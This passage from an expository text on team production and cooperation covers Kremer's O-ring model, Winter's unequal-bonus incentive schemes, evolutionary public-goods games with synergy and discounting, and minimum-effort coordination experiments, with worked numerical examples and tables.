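On average, this arrangement loses only half a per cent of the surplus. But the second partner's lapse can be detected only when the first happens to contribute nothing, so the fine has to be about 24 times the entire surplus. She never pays it in equilibrium, but she must be able to pay it. Legros and Matthews point out that how close a partnership can get to efficiency depends on how much liability its members can bear.

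## An O-ring production chain: multiplied quality and unequal pay

In 1986, cold weather stopped the O-rings, the rubber seals in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, from working properly. The shuttle broke apart as a result, even though thousands of other components were fine. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) named a production function after the seals. The function describes work in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the whole product.

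A worker's contribution is now the quality of her work, q, which is the average share of the product's full value that survives her task. A q of 0.95 can mean that she ruins one product in twenty, or that she takes 5 per cent off the value of every product. With one worker for each of N tasks, and leaving out capital, expected output is

N × B × (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_N)

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Quantity can't replace quality here, so a restaurant can't make up for one good chef by hiring two mediocre ones.

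Ten workers with a q of 0.99 preserve 90 per cent of the product's value, while ten with a q of 0.95 preserve only 60 per cent. With a hundred workers, these figures drop to 37 per cent and 0.6 per cent. The geometric mean of the qualities stays at 0.99 or 0.95 however many workers of the same quality join.

Without the geometric mean's N-th root, a longer chain doesn't reduce the damage from one careless worker, and it has more workers who could be careless.

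The N-th root also makes the result depend on how an analyst counts tasks. Kremer points out that a waiter's job can count as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each. Suppose the cook has a q of 0.90. The product is 0.87 on either count, but the geometric mean rises from 0.93 to 0.97 when the waiter's job counts as three tasks instead of one.

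Fragility also limits how complex a product can be. Kremer lets firms choose N and assumes that more complex products are worth more per worker, with diminishing returns. If B grows with the square root of N, for example, output per worker is highest at about 50 tasks when q is 0.99 and at about 10 when q is 0.95. About 60 per cent of the full value survives in both cases, because firms with better workers add tasks until the expected loss is just as large. Under the geometric mean, firms would have no reason to stop adding tasks as long as B kept rising.

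### Why good workers end up together

Suppose a flawless product is worth 100 and takes two workers. Two of the four available workers have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.6. If a firm pairs workers with equal q, the expected values are 81 and 36, or 117 in total. Two mixed pairs have expected values of 54 each, or 108 in total.

Competition leads to the better arrangement. A firm with one 0.9 worker gains 27 by hiring another instead of a 0.6 worker. A firm with a 0.6 worker gains only 18 from the same choice, so the first firm outbids it. Kremer proves the general result from a positive cross-derivative, which means one worker's skill is worth more when her colleagues are more skilled.

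The geometric mean has this property too. In the same example, pairing like with like produces 150 under all three rules, while mixed pairs produce 147 under the geometric mean, 120 under the minimum and 150 under the arithmetic mean. A tendency for workers of similar skill to share an employer is therefore some evidence against additive production, but it doesn't show which complementary rule the firm follows.

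Wages distinguish the rules better. In Kremer's competitive market, a worker earns B × q^N. In a chain of ten, a worker with a q of 0.99 therefore earns 51 per cent more than one with a q of 0.95, although her skill is only 4 per cent higher. Under the geometric mean, she would earn 4 per cent more. Kremer uses the steep rise in wages under multiplication to help explain why incomes differ so much between rich and poor countries.

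As evidence, the article lists ten broad facts that fit the model, such as secretaries earning more at investment banks than at retail banks. Kremer accepts that each may have other causes. Several follow from sorting alone, and Kremer shows that sorting still occurs when the exponent on the product is below 1/N, where returns to skill diminish. The geometric mean, with an exponent of exactly 1/N, lies on the border of that range. Kremer leaves it to future evidence to show which side a given industry is on.

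Two changes to the chain alter who should work where. If workers can spot a defective item before passing it on, the best ones should work at the end, where a mistake wastes the most earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands. If two people do the same critical task and one serves as a backup, as with two pilots, pairing strong with weak is better than pairing like with like. With the same four workers, the two like pairs have a 99 and an 84 per cent chance that at least one member gets it right, while each mixed pair has a 96 per cent chance.

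### Three identical workers

Kremer mostly treats quality as something a worker brings to the job. In *Incentives and Discrimination* (2003, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2004), Winter instead lets workers choose whether to work or shirk.

Suppose an outside firm employs three identical workers with one task each. Working costs a worker 1 and guarantees that her task succeeds. If she shirks, it succeeds with probability 1/2. The project succeeds only if all three tasks do, so its probability of success is 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 or 1 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 of the workers work. This probability is Kremer's product with each q equal to 1 or 1/2.

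The firm can see only whether the project succeeds, and it pays each worker a bonus if it does. The firm keeps whatever is left over, so Holmström's result about teams that share out everything they produce does not apply. Effort is worthwhile for a worker if the bonus, multiplied by the amount that effort raises the chance of success, is at least 1.

| Other workers who work | Chance of success if she shirks | Chance if she works | Bonus she needs |
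|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 8 |

(At exactly these amounts she is indifferent, so in practice the firm adds a cent.)

If everyone's bonus is 2, everyone working is an equilibrium, and each worker gets 2 − 1 = 1. Everyone shirking is also an equilibrium, because each worker then gets 2/8 = 0.25 on average, while one who started working alone would get 2/4 − 1 = −0.5. If success is worth 20 to the firm, the firm and its workers together get 17 when everyone works and 2.5 when everyone shirks, so the cooperation gap is 14.5. If one of the three workers shirks, the total falls from 17 to 8.

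To get rid of the bad equilibrium, the firm has to set bonuses one worker at a time. If every bonus is below 8, nobody wants to be the only one working, so everyone shirking remains an equilibrium. One worker must therefore get 8, and she then works whatever the others do. If the other two both have bonuses below 4, they can still both shirk, so a second worker must get 4. The third needs only 2, because both colleagues will now work.

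The firm pays a total of 14 instead of 6. The extra 8 keeps the group working even if its members fear that somebody will defect, but one actual shirker would still halve the project's chance of success. The extra money isn't wasted, because it goes from the firm to the workers.

Whether the firm should pay for insurance depends on how likely the collapse is. With a project worth 20, the firm earns 14 at the good equilibrium with equal bonuses, 1.75 at the bad one, and 6 for certain if it pays for insurance, so insurance is worthwhile only if the chance of collapse is above 65 per cent. For a project worth 100, the threshold is about 10 per cent. The firm in Winter's model doesn't make this comparison, because it requires full effort in every equilibrium.

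The three workers are identical, yet one gets four times as much as another, and the choice of who gets more is arbitrary. Tiny differences in effort cost are enough to determine the order. In lecture slides with the same title, Winter (2024) gives the workers effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest bonuses are then 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, and the largest goes to the worker with the lowest effort cost.

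Winter also shows that equal bonuses of 2 are enough if the workers can agree on a plan, because all three prefer the good equilibrium. The firm needs the unequal bonuses only when its workers can't coordinate.

### The price under other rules

The same calculation works for other combining rules. The table below gives the total bonuses when the chance of success equals the product, mean or minimum of the workers' qualities. A shirker's quality is again 1/2.

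| Rule | 3 workers: full effort is an equilibrium | 3 workers: it is the only one | 10 workers: full effort is an equilibrium | 10 workers: it is the only one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 6 | 14 | 20 | 2,046 |
| Geometric mean | 14.5 | 18.6 | 149 | 208 |
| Arithmetic mean | 18 | 18 | 200 | 200 |
| Minimum | 6 | Impossible | 20 | Impossible |

Under the product, each additional worker roughly doubles the cost of ensuring that everyone works, because the first worker must be willing to work even when everyone else is shirking and her own effort hardly matters. With ten workers, her bonus alone is 1,024. Under the geometric mean, ensuring that everyone works adds 28 per cent to the bonuses with three workers and 39 per cent with ten, and never more than 44 per cent in this example. Under the arithmetic mean it adds nothing, because a worker's effort is worth the same whatever the others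 do.

The strict weakest-link rule makes the good equilibrium cheapest for the firm, but only under this rule can success bonuses of any size fail to remove the bad equilibrium. If two colleagues are shirking, a third worker's effort leaves the lowest quality at 1/2, so she gains nothing by working.

Winter proves that every worker must get a different bonus if and only if there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional person who works raises the chance of success by more than the one before. The product and the geometric mean both meet this condition. *Pay Equality Among Heterogeneous Agents* (Hoffman, Kambhampati and Kaplan, 2023) shows that equal pay can still be cheapest if the workers differ in certain ways. Suppose one worker succeeds half the time when she shirks and a second succeeds two-thirds of the time. A bonus of 3 each makes the first willing to work even if the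 second shirks, and the second willing to work if the first does.

Hoffman and colleagues apply this to basketball. Every player on the team that won the 2022 National Basketball Association championship received the same playoff bonus of $371,233, although some contributed far more than others. Their model also fits the typical productivity of a team's best player, second best and so on. Both findings are weak support for the theory, because productivity has to fall when players are ranked from best to worst, and teams may split bonuses equally simply because players think it fair.

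### Cheaper ways to prevent collapse

In Winter's model, the firm tells each worker what bonuses the others will get. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, find that the firm can save money by keeping bonuses secret, and that identical workers then receive equal pay.

Their method is easiest to follow with two workers, who would need bonuses of 4 and 2 if the bonuses were public. The firm secretly draws a number, gives it to one worker chosen at random and gives the next number up to the other. A worker with number 1 gets a bonus of 4 and works whatever her colleague does. A worker with number 2 knows that her colleague has number 1 or number 3, with equal probability. Even if she expects a colleague with number 3 to shirk, she knows that one with number 1 will work, so a bonus of 2.67 is enough. A worker with number 3 can then count on a colleague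 with number 2 in the same way, and so on up the list. If the list is long, workers rarely get the first or last number, so almost all of them get 2.67 and the total is about 5.3 instead of 6.

For the three workers, the bonus is 24/7, or about 3.43 each, and the total is 10.3. For ten workers, the total is about 100, compared with 2,046 when bonuses are public. Secrecy therefore changes how the bonuses are divided and, in large teams, also removes most of the cost of certainty.

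However, the firm can lose this saving if workers can prove to each other what their contracts say. Halac and colleagues show that in one equilibrium all the workers do so, and the firm does no better than with public bonuses. They suggest this may help explain why many employers forbid staff to discuss pay. The scheme also relies on workers trusting long chains of reasoning, since someone who draws number 40 has to trust 39 earlier inferences.

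Letting workers see each other's effort lowers bonuses more than keeping pay secret does. Winter's slides note that bonuses can be lower when workers act in turn and see what earlier ones did. With three workers, the last still needs a bonus of 2, and she works only if both of the others have. If the second shirks, the third does too, and the chance of success drops from 1 to 1/4, so a bonus of 4/3 is enough for the second. If the first shirks, both of the others do too, and the chance drops to 1/8, so the first needs only 8/7. The bonuses total about 4.5, less than the total when the employer simply hopes for the good equilibrium.

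If the firm can see who worked, it can pay each worker her cost plus a tiny bonus. Working is then each person's best choice whatever the others do, and the firm pays barely more than 3 in total. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of Western and Soviet work on incentives, reports a theorem by Novikov and Tsvetkov that covers this case.

| What the firm does | Total bonuses for three workers |
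|---|---|
| Pays for effort it can see | 3 |
| Lets workers act in turn and see earlier effort | 4.5 |
| Pays equal bonuses and hopes for the good equilibrium | 6 |
| Keeps bonuses secret | 10.3 |
| Makes bonuses public | 14 |

Often only a colleague can judge whether someone has done the work, as when engineers review each other's code. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) shows that such reviews can create a collapse equilibrium even when the tasks don't depend on each other. In the paper's model, only an engineer who does her own task learns enough to evaluate a similar one. If two engineers' pay depends on each other's reports, both may shirk because each expects the other's report to be uninformative.

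The cheapest contract that rules this out is a chain. The team leader checks the engineer whose task is closest to the leader's own expertise, that engineer checks the next, and nobody's report affects the pay of someone above her. This costs more than mutual review because it ignores useful information from engineers lower in the chain. It also leads the firm to keep its projects too close to what the leader already knows.

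Ensuring cooperation is much easier when efforts are substitutes. According to the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), if each extra worker adds less than the last and workers can only work or shirk, losing one worker doesn't discourage the rest, and equilibria are essentially unique. There can be several equilibria if workers have more than two options. Even then, *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) proves that a firm can adjust any contract so that every equilibrium gives it at least a fixed fraction of what it would have had at the equilibrium it hoped for.

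### When synergy makes people work less

A firm might also avoid trouble by choosing a team with less synergy. *On Broadway and strip malls* (Bel, Smirnov and Wait, 2012) starts from Brian Uzzi and Jarrett Spiro's finding that Broadway shows did better when more of the team had worked together before, but only up to a point. The usual explanation for this limit is that newcomers bring new ideas. The paper proposes that people who have worked together before may also put in less effort.

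Their synergy is the reverse of the geometric mean. It is positive when nobody makes any effort, because people who know each other already coordinate well, and it shrinks as effort rises, because strangers who work hard get to know each other too. The firm can't write a contract on effort. Once the work is done, it bargains with its two workers, and each worker ends up with half of the value v she creates individually, plus a third of the synergy S, minus her effort cost C. She therefore chooses the effort e at which

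½ × v′(e) + ⅓ × ∂S/∂e = C′(e)

With unfamiliar partners, S is zero, so the middle term disappears. With familiar partners, that term is negative or zero, so they never work harder than strangers and usually work less.

The firm receives half of each individual value and a third of the synergy. It is sure to prefer strangers if their extra effort costs them, in total, at least a third of the synergy that the familiar pair would have produced. Strangers choose the extra effort only if their half of the extra output covers its cost. The firm gets the other half without bearing that cost, so it gains at least as much as the effort costs the workers, and it loses only its third of the synergy.

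In one version of the example, each worker who exerts effort e creates 200e at a cost of 100e², and the synergy is 75 × (1.1 − the square of total effort).

| | Familiar pair | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Effort each | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Synergy | 49.2 | 0 |
| Firm's payoff | 83.1 | 100 |
| Each worker's payoff | 38.6 | 25 |
| Everyone's payoff combined | 160.3 | 150 |

The extra effort costs the strangers 27.8, well above a third of the synergy, which is 16.4. The firm ignores the workers' effort costs, so it picks the strangers, although the familiar pair would produce more for everyone combined. Bel and colleagues prove that whenever the firm chooses the familiar pair, that pair is also best overall. The workers themselves always prefer a familiar partner.

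None of this applies to a venture whose synergy is a geometric mean. The synergy grows with effort, so the middle term in the equation is positive and complementary partners work harder than strangers. A firm that bargains in this way would therefore never choose strangers.

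## An evolving population: from additive benefits to all-or-nothing cooperation

Some yeast cells release an enzyme that breaks down sucrose outside the cell, and their neighbours can absorb the resulting sugar. A cell that makes no enzyme saves resources and still gets fed. The cells don't choose whether to cooperate, but natural selection can favour one type over the other. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) modelled such populations in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, using a single number, w, to set how strongly contributions reinforce each other.

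The population is very large and its members meet in random groups of N. A cooperator pays a cost c and a defector pays nothing. The first cooperator in a group creates a benefit b, the second adds w × b, the third adds w² × b, and so on. All N members share the total equally, so if k of them cooperate, each receives

(b/N) × (1 + w + w² + … + w^(k−1))

and the cooperators then pay c. At w = 1 the benefits are additive. When w is above 1 there is synergy, because each further cooperator adds more than the one before. When w is below 1, each adds less, as when the cells already have nearly enough sugar. Hauert and colleagues call this discounting, though it has nothing to do with valuing the future less than the present.

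The usual model of how such a population changes is *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy becomes more common if it earns more than the average and rarer if it earns less. This can happen because successful individuals have more offspring or because others imitate them.

### When cooperators spread

Suppose j of a member's N − 1 companions cooperate. If the member cooperates too, its own share of the benefit rises by (b/N) × w^j, and it pays c. Now let x be the share of cooperators in the population. Each companion multiplies the gain by w with probability x and leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − x, so on average each multiplies it by 1 − x + wx. The companions are independent of each other, so the average advantage of cooperating is

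(b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c

Cooperators spread when this expression is positive. It rises with x if w is above 1 and falls if w is below 1, so its signs at x = 0 and x = 1 determine the outcome. It is b/N − c when cooperators are rare and (b/N)w^(N−1) − c when nearly everyone cooperates. The table uses four cases that Hauert and colleagues plot, with N = 5 and b = 10.

| c | w | Advantage when cooperators are rare | Advantage when nearly all cooperate | Outcome | Cooperation gap |
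|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/4 | −1 | −2.4 | Defection | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3/4 | +1 | −0.4 | Coexistence, with 64% cooperating | 1.1 |
| 3 | 4/3 | −1 | +3.3 | Two stable outcomes, with a threshold at 32% | 16.3 or 0 |
| 1 | 4/3 | +1 | +5.3 | Cooperation | 0 |

In the third case, cooperation takes over if more than 32 per cent of the population cooperates at the start, and dies out if fewer do. This is the evolutionary version of a collapse equilibrium, and it requires synergy. With additive benefits, the advantage of cooperating is b/N − c whatever the others do, so the same type takes over regardless of the starting share.

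Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group, even in the fourth case, because they get the same benefit without bearing c. Cooperation still spreads in the fourth case because a defector that switched would raise its own share by more than c.

Yeast probably belongs in the second row. Hauert and colleagues cite experiments by Duncan Greig and Michael Travisano in which cheating was advantageous only when a substantial part of the population was making the enzyme. Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann (2014), in *Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping*, add that yeast growth rises less than proportionally with glucose, which is discounting. Their example of synergy is the gut bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium*, which releases substances that inflame the gut and drive out competitors. The inflammation appears to rise more than proportionally with the amount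 released.

### One defector among five

If everyone else cooperates, one defector removes the last and largest step of a synergistic benefit. The share lost is

w^(N−1) / (1 + w + … + w^(N−1))

In a group of five, a single defector removes 20 per cent of the full-cooperation benefit at w = 1, 52 per cent at w = 2 and 75 per cent at w = 4. So "a single defector destroys the premium" is true to a degree that depends on w, and most values of w fall between the additive case and complete loss.

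Once w is well above 1, enlarging the group does little to reduce the share of the benefit lost when one member defects. As N grows, that share approaches 1 − 1/w, which is half at w = 2. Each defector then divides the benefit by about w, much as each careless worker in Kremer's model multiplies the product's value by a fraction. Winter's three-worker example fits the formula exactly with w = 2, except that it includes a one-in-eight chance of success when all three shirk.

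Comparing different values of w at the same b is misleading, because synergy also increases the total benefit. Full cooperation in a group of five produces 5b at w = 1 and 31b at w = 2. The same problem affects comparisons between group sizes. Hauert and colleagues conclude that larger groups generally favour defection, but with synergy this trend eventually reverses. In the third case above, the threshold is 32 per cent for groups of five, 39 per cent for groups of ten and only 17 per cent for groups of fifty. Cooperation gets easier in groups of fifty because the first cooperator adds 10 to the benefit and the fiftieth adds about 13 million, an increase no real group could match.

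The next table therefore fixes the benefit of full cooperation at 4c per member in a group of five.

| w | Benefit lost with one defector | Benefit lost with two | What happens to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 10% | Settles at 33% of the population |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | Dies out |
| 2 | 52% | 77% | Spreads from above 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% | Spreads from above 68% |
| All or nothing | 100% | 100% | Spreads from above 71% |

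Under the additive rule, a member of a fully cooperative group who defects loses 0.8c of benefit and saves c, so defecting leaves that member better off. At w = 2 the same member loses about 2.1c. The defector shares the harm it does to the others, which keeps cooperation stable once it is common. But the first cooperator in a group gets back only 0.13c for a cost of c, compared with 0.8c under the additive rule, so cooperation can't start in a population of defectors.

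### All or nothing

The last row is the limit of the model as w grows while the benefit of full cooperation stays the same. Let B be what each member receives when all N cooperate. As w rises, the last cooperator's step comes to make up almost the whole of B, and in the limit the group gets nothing unless everyone cooperates. (With yes-or-no choices, the minimum, the geometric mean and the product all give this rule.)

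A member's contribution then matters only if all N − 1 companions cooperate, which has probability x^(N−1). The advantage of cooperating is B × x^(N−1) − c, and cooperation spreads only from above

x = (c/B)^(1/(N−1))

With B = 4c, the threshold is 0.71 for groups of five and 0.93 for groups of twenty. In both cases a cooperator needs a one-in-four chance that all its companions cooperate too. If 90 per cent of the population cooperates, that chance is 66 per cent in a group of five but only 14 per cent in a group of twenty, so cooperation would spread to the whole population with groups of five and collapse with groups of twenty. Each member's payoff is 3c lower after collapse than under full cooperation, whatever the group size.

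In an infinite population, cooperation never recovers from below the threshold, but in a finite population chance can carry it across in either direction. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, studied finite populations in which individuals copy each other, payoffs only slightly affect whom they copy, and new strategies rarely appear. They let the return depend on the number of cooperators in any way, and found that only the return at full cooperation determines whether cooperators are more common than defectors in the long run. For a population of 100, B must exceed about 5.2c in groups of five and 24.8c in groups of twenty.

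With B = 4c, cooperation is therefore at a disadvantage in the long run for every w in the table. This is partly because the advantage of cooperating, averaged over all values of x from 0 to 1, equals B/N − c whatever w is. Synergy lowers this advantage when cooperators are rare and raises it when they are common, and the two changes cancel in the average. The threshold still matters when payoffs strongly affect whom individuals copy, because a population then rarely drifts against selection.

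### One bad apple

A project may need several volunteers but not everyone. *When does one bad apple spoil the barrel?* (Myatt and Wallace, 2008) analyses a game in which such a project succeeds if at least m people from a larger pool contribute. Everyone in the pool then gets v, and each contributor gives up c. The game has a collapse equilibrium in which nobody contributes and many equilibria in which exactly m people do.

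An earlier version of the analysis, Myatt and Wallace (2003), in *Evolution in Teams*, explains how a group moves between them. One person at a time reconsiders, and chooses whatever is best given what the others are doing at that moment. Costs and benefits vary a little at random, so now and then someone quits a team that needs her or joins when there is no team to join. Breaking up a team takes one such unlikely decision. Building one from nothing takes m − 1, since the last volunteer has a good reason to join. If the random variation is small, and equally large for costs and net benefits, the group has a team nearly all the time when

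(v − c)² > (m − 1)c²

The two sides measure how hard it is to break a team and how hard it is to build one. When v = 4c, teams last if they have nine or fewer members, but not if they have more than ten.

The "bad apple" is an extra person in the pool with a higher cost than the rest. She is rarely in the team, because others can contribute at lower cost, but if she joins she is more likely than anyone else to quit. Suppose c = 1, v = 4 and her cost is 2. Without her, breaking a team has a difficulty of 9. With her, the easiest way for a team to fail has a difficulty of 7. She joins when the team doesn't need her, stays until it does, and then quits (4 for joining and 4 for quitting, minus 1 because someone else can easily replace her in between). Building a team of nine has a difficulty of 8, so adding her to the pool changes the group from nearly always having a team to nearly never having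 one.

For a team of five, building has a difficulty of only 4, so the team should survive when she is added. But in Myatt and Wallace's 2003 simulations, adding her to a pool of six leaves the group without a team most of the time when there is little randomness. Solving the game with their stated payoffs and amount of randomness, however, gives a team about 99 per cent of the time. Adding her can make a team fail, but this seems to happen only when the team was already close to failing.

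The 2008 paper treats the bad apple as a reason to limit who may contribute. That advice applies to projects with more potential volunteers than places, but not to those where everyone in the pool is indispensable.

All-or-nothing rules also have an advantage over additive ones. In *Evolution, Teamwork and Collective Action*, Myatt and Wallace (2009) asked which rule for turning contributions into a public good produces the most welfare when play moves between equilibria over time. The best rules produce nothing below some threshold of combined effort. This fits the case with B = 4c, where cooperation is not stable under additive benefits.

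### Relatives

So far the groups have been random, but many organisms live among relatives. According to *Hamilton's rule*, a gene for helping spreads if the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds the cost to the helper. Peña and colleagues combine this rule with synergy. Their coefficient κ measures how closely an individual is related to its companions, adjusted for how much they compete with each other. In their model, an individual helps with probability x, which evolves in small steps.

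When the whole group shares the benefit, a helper's contribution counts once for itself and κ times for each of its N − 1 companions. The advantage of helping becomes

[1 + κ(N − 1)] × (b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c

Relatedness therefore works like a lower cost and leaves the pattern of synergy unchanged. In groups of five, again with B = 4c, any κ above 1/16 lets helping take over completely under the additive rule, whereas a κ of 0.25 only lowers the threshold from 71 to 59 per cent under the all-or-nothing rule. No amount of relatedness removes the collapse equilibrium, because relatives have almost no benefit to share when helping is very rare.

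That last result depends on evolution proceeding in small steps. If a mutant that always helps lived only with its own clones, their group would get the full benefit at once.

Relatedness can change the pattern itself when only some members benefit. For example, some *Salmonella* cells burst when they release inflammatory substances, so only the others gain. Peña and colleagues find that, for this kind of helping, strong synergy among relatives can produce a threshold below which helping dies out and above which helpers and non-helpers coexist stably.

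With synergy, the benefit in Hamilton's rule is no longer a single number, because it depends on how many others help. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, adds terms to the rule for such effects. Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that the extended rule describes selection better but doesn't predict its outcome, because the method takes that outcome as given.

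### Partial effort and foresight

Hauert and colleagues give the whole population one group size and one fixed w. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) lets individuals play in both pairs and groups of three. If one size has synergy and the other has discounting, the population can end up in either full cooperation or a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, which never happens with a single group size. In *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025), cooperation makes discounting more likely and defection makes synergy more likely.

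A more important omission is graded effort, since each individual gives everything or nothing. Even in Peña and colleagues' model, an individual with a 50 per cent probability of helping gives nothing half the time, rather than always giving half. The high thresholds depend on this all-or-nothing choice. Under the geometric mean with quadratic costs, the five dike owners recovered from heights of a hundredth of a foot because each owner could gain by adding a little. When individuals in groups of five must give everything or nothing, cooperation collapses even if 70 per cent of the population cooperates.

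The models also leave out foresight. Cells at 70 per cent cooperation can't know that another one or two percentage points would make cooperating worthwhile, and the volunteers in Myatt and Wallace's game respond only to what others are doing now. People can anticipate what others will do, and if they trust the others to follow, they may accept a loss for a few rounds to get the group past the threshold.

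## Laboratory groups in the minimum-effort game

Foresight didn't help the large groups in the best-known laboratory test of the minimum rule. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put students into groups of 14 to 16 and let them play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every student privately chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars,

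0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

The students couldn't talk to each other, and after each round they usually learned only the lowest effort. The table gives the payoffs for four of the seven levels.

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | – | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.90 | 0.50 |
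| 1 | – | – | – | 0.70 |

As in the dike example, any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium with the highest level. The cooperation gap at the lowest equilibrium is 60 cents per student per round.

The students' first choices varied widely, but effort then fell quickly. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that 72 per cent of them reached the lowest level within ten rounds. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) reports that the minimum was 1 in all seven groups in every round after the third. Students who still chose more than 1 after that were paying for effort that had no effect.

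They hadn't misunderstood the game. Some groups went on to play a version in which effort was free, and 84 per cent of the students chose 7 straight away. By the fifth round, 96 per cent had reached it. When the experimenters brought back the old cost, 84 per cent dropped to the lowest level within five rounds, so the good experience didn't carry over. (For the minimum rule, 96 per cent isn't even very high. If each of 15 people independently chooses 7 with that probability, somebody chooses less nearly half the time.)

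Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. Of 14 pairs who stayed together, 12 reached the top level. When students changed partners every round, their choices drifted without a clear trend. Weber combines these results with those of several later experiments, all with seven effort levels:

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 in round five | Minimum of 1 in round five |
|---|---|---|---|
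| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

### Why the size of the group matters

A larger group has the same equilibria as a pair, but a high choice requires more confidence in each of the others. A student who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else also chooses 7, and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. If people consider only those two choices, she needs at least an even chance that all the others will choose 7, the same confidence that an owner of the all-or-nothing dike needs. In a pair, the other person has to be at least 50 per cent likely to choose 7, while in a group of 15, if the others choose independently, each of the 14 has to be at least 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

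This is also the threshold at which all-or-nothing cooperation would spread in an evolving population that met in groups of 15. Crawford uses evolutionary reasoning to explain the results. If the whole population plays in one big group, a single person who switches to low effort makes low effort the better choice for everybody, so the high-effort equilibrium survives only if nobody ever tries anything else. In Crawford's version, students learn their strategies instead of inheriting them, and they do so by assuming that the others will go on behaving roughly as they have so far.

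The step from two people to three seems especially hard. Marc Knez and Colin Camerer, who ran some of the experiments in the table, suggested that partners in a pair only have to think about each other's beliefs, while a member of a trio also has to think about what the other two believe about one another.

### A threshold for cost and group size

None of this says how large is too large. One way to get a number is to find a *potential*, a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes her choice. If each player gets b × min − c·a_i, the potential is

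V = b × min(a_1, …, a_N) − c × (a_1 + … + a_N)

To check this, suppose one player raises her effort. The first term changes by the same amount as her benefit, and only her own cost changes in the second term.

When all players choose the same level a, the potential is (b − Nc) × a, so it is highest at the top level if b exceeds Nc and at the bottom level if b is less than Nc. In the 1990 experiment, b was 0.20 and c was 0.10. For a group of 15, the potential falls by 1.30 with each step up in level. For a pair, it is zero at every level.

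The potential differs from the group's total payoff because it counts everyone's costs but only one person's benefit. The total payoff is highest at the top level whenever b exceeds c. When b is between c and Nc, the potential is instead highest at the bottom level.

The same threshold decided whether contributions to the dike patrol survived under the arithmetic and geometric means, because both give the same potential when contributions are equal. If members share a benefit b × G and bear their own costs, the potential is b × G minus the sum of the costs, whatever the combining rule G. All rules in the CES family give the same G when everyone contributes the same amount a, so the potential is then (b − Nc) × a. Under the two means, no positive common level other than the one that maximizes this potential is an equilibrium, unless b equals Nc. Under the minimum, there is a range of equilibria,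 and maximizing the potential selects one of them.

With the dike's quadratic costs, the potential when five owners all build to height m is 10m − 2.5m², which is highest at 2 feet. Cornes and Hartley's limit, taken by making the combining rule gradually stricter, also gave 2 feet.

#### Where the threshold comes from

No member of a group cares about its potential, so the group has no obvious reason to maximise it. In *Minimum-effort coordination games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001) supply a reason by letting players make mistakes. Players in their model choose efforts with higher expected payoffs more often than those with lower ones. This leads to a *logit equilibrium*, a distribution of efforts in which each player's choices are a noisy response to everyone else's. The minimum rule has exactly one such equilibrium, which maximises the expected potential plus a term that increases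 with randomness, weighted by the amount of noise, μ.

The condition for this equilibrium shows how the threshold arises. Let F(a) be the probability that a given player chooses an effort below a, and let f(a) be the density of choices at a. A little more effort from a player at a raises the minimum only if all N − 1 others are above her, which has probability (1 − F)^(N−1). The logit condition is then

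μ × f′(a) = f(a) × [b × (1 − F(a))^(N−1) − c]

Adding this up over all possible efforts gives

μ × (density at the highest effort − density at the lowest effort) = b/N − c

The b/N arises because each of N people choosing from the same distribution has a 1/N chance of being the lowest. Averaged over her possible positions, a player's extra effort is therefore worth b/N to her and costs c. Under the arithmetic mean, it is worth b/N whatever her position. At any noise level, the top effort is more common than the bottom one exactly when b exceeds Nc. As the noise disappears, choices concentrate at the top or the bottom.

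Players don't have to calculate any of this. The same three economists show in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (2004) that people who keep adjusting their choices towards higher payoffs, with random errors, settle into a stable pattern in any game that has a potential function.

### Experiments that vary the cost of effort

The original experiments are a poor test of this threshold. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out that the large groups were either far above or far below it. The ratio Nc/b was about 7 when effort was costly and 0 when it was free. For pairs, the ratio was exactly 1, where the potential cannot be used to predict effort.

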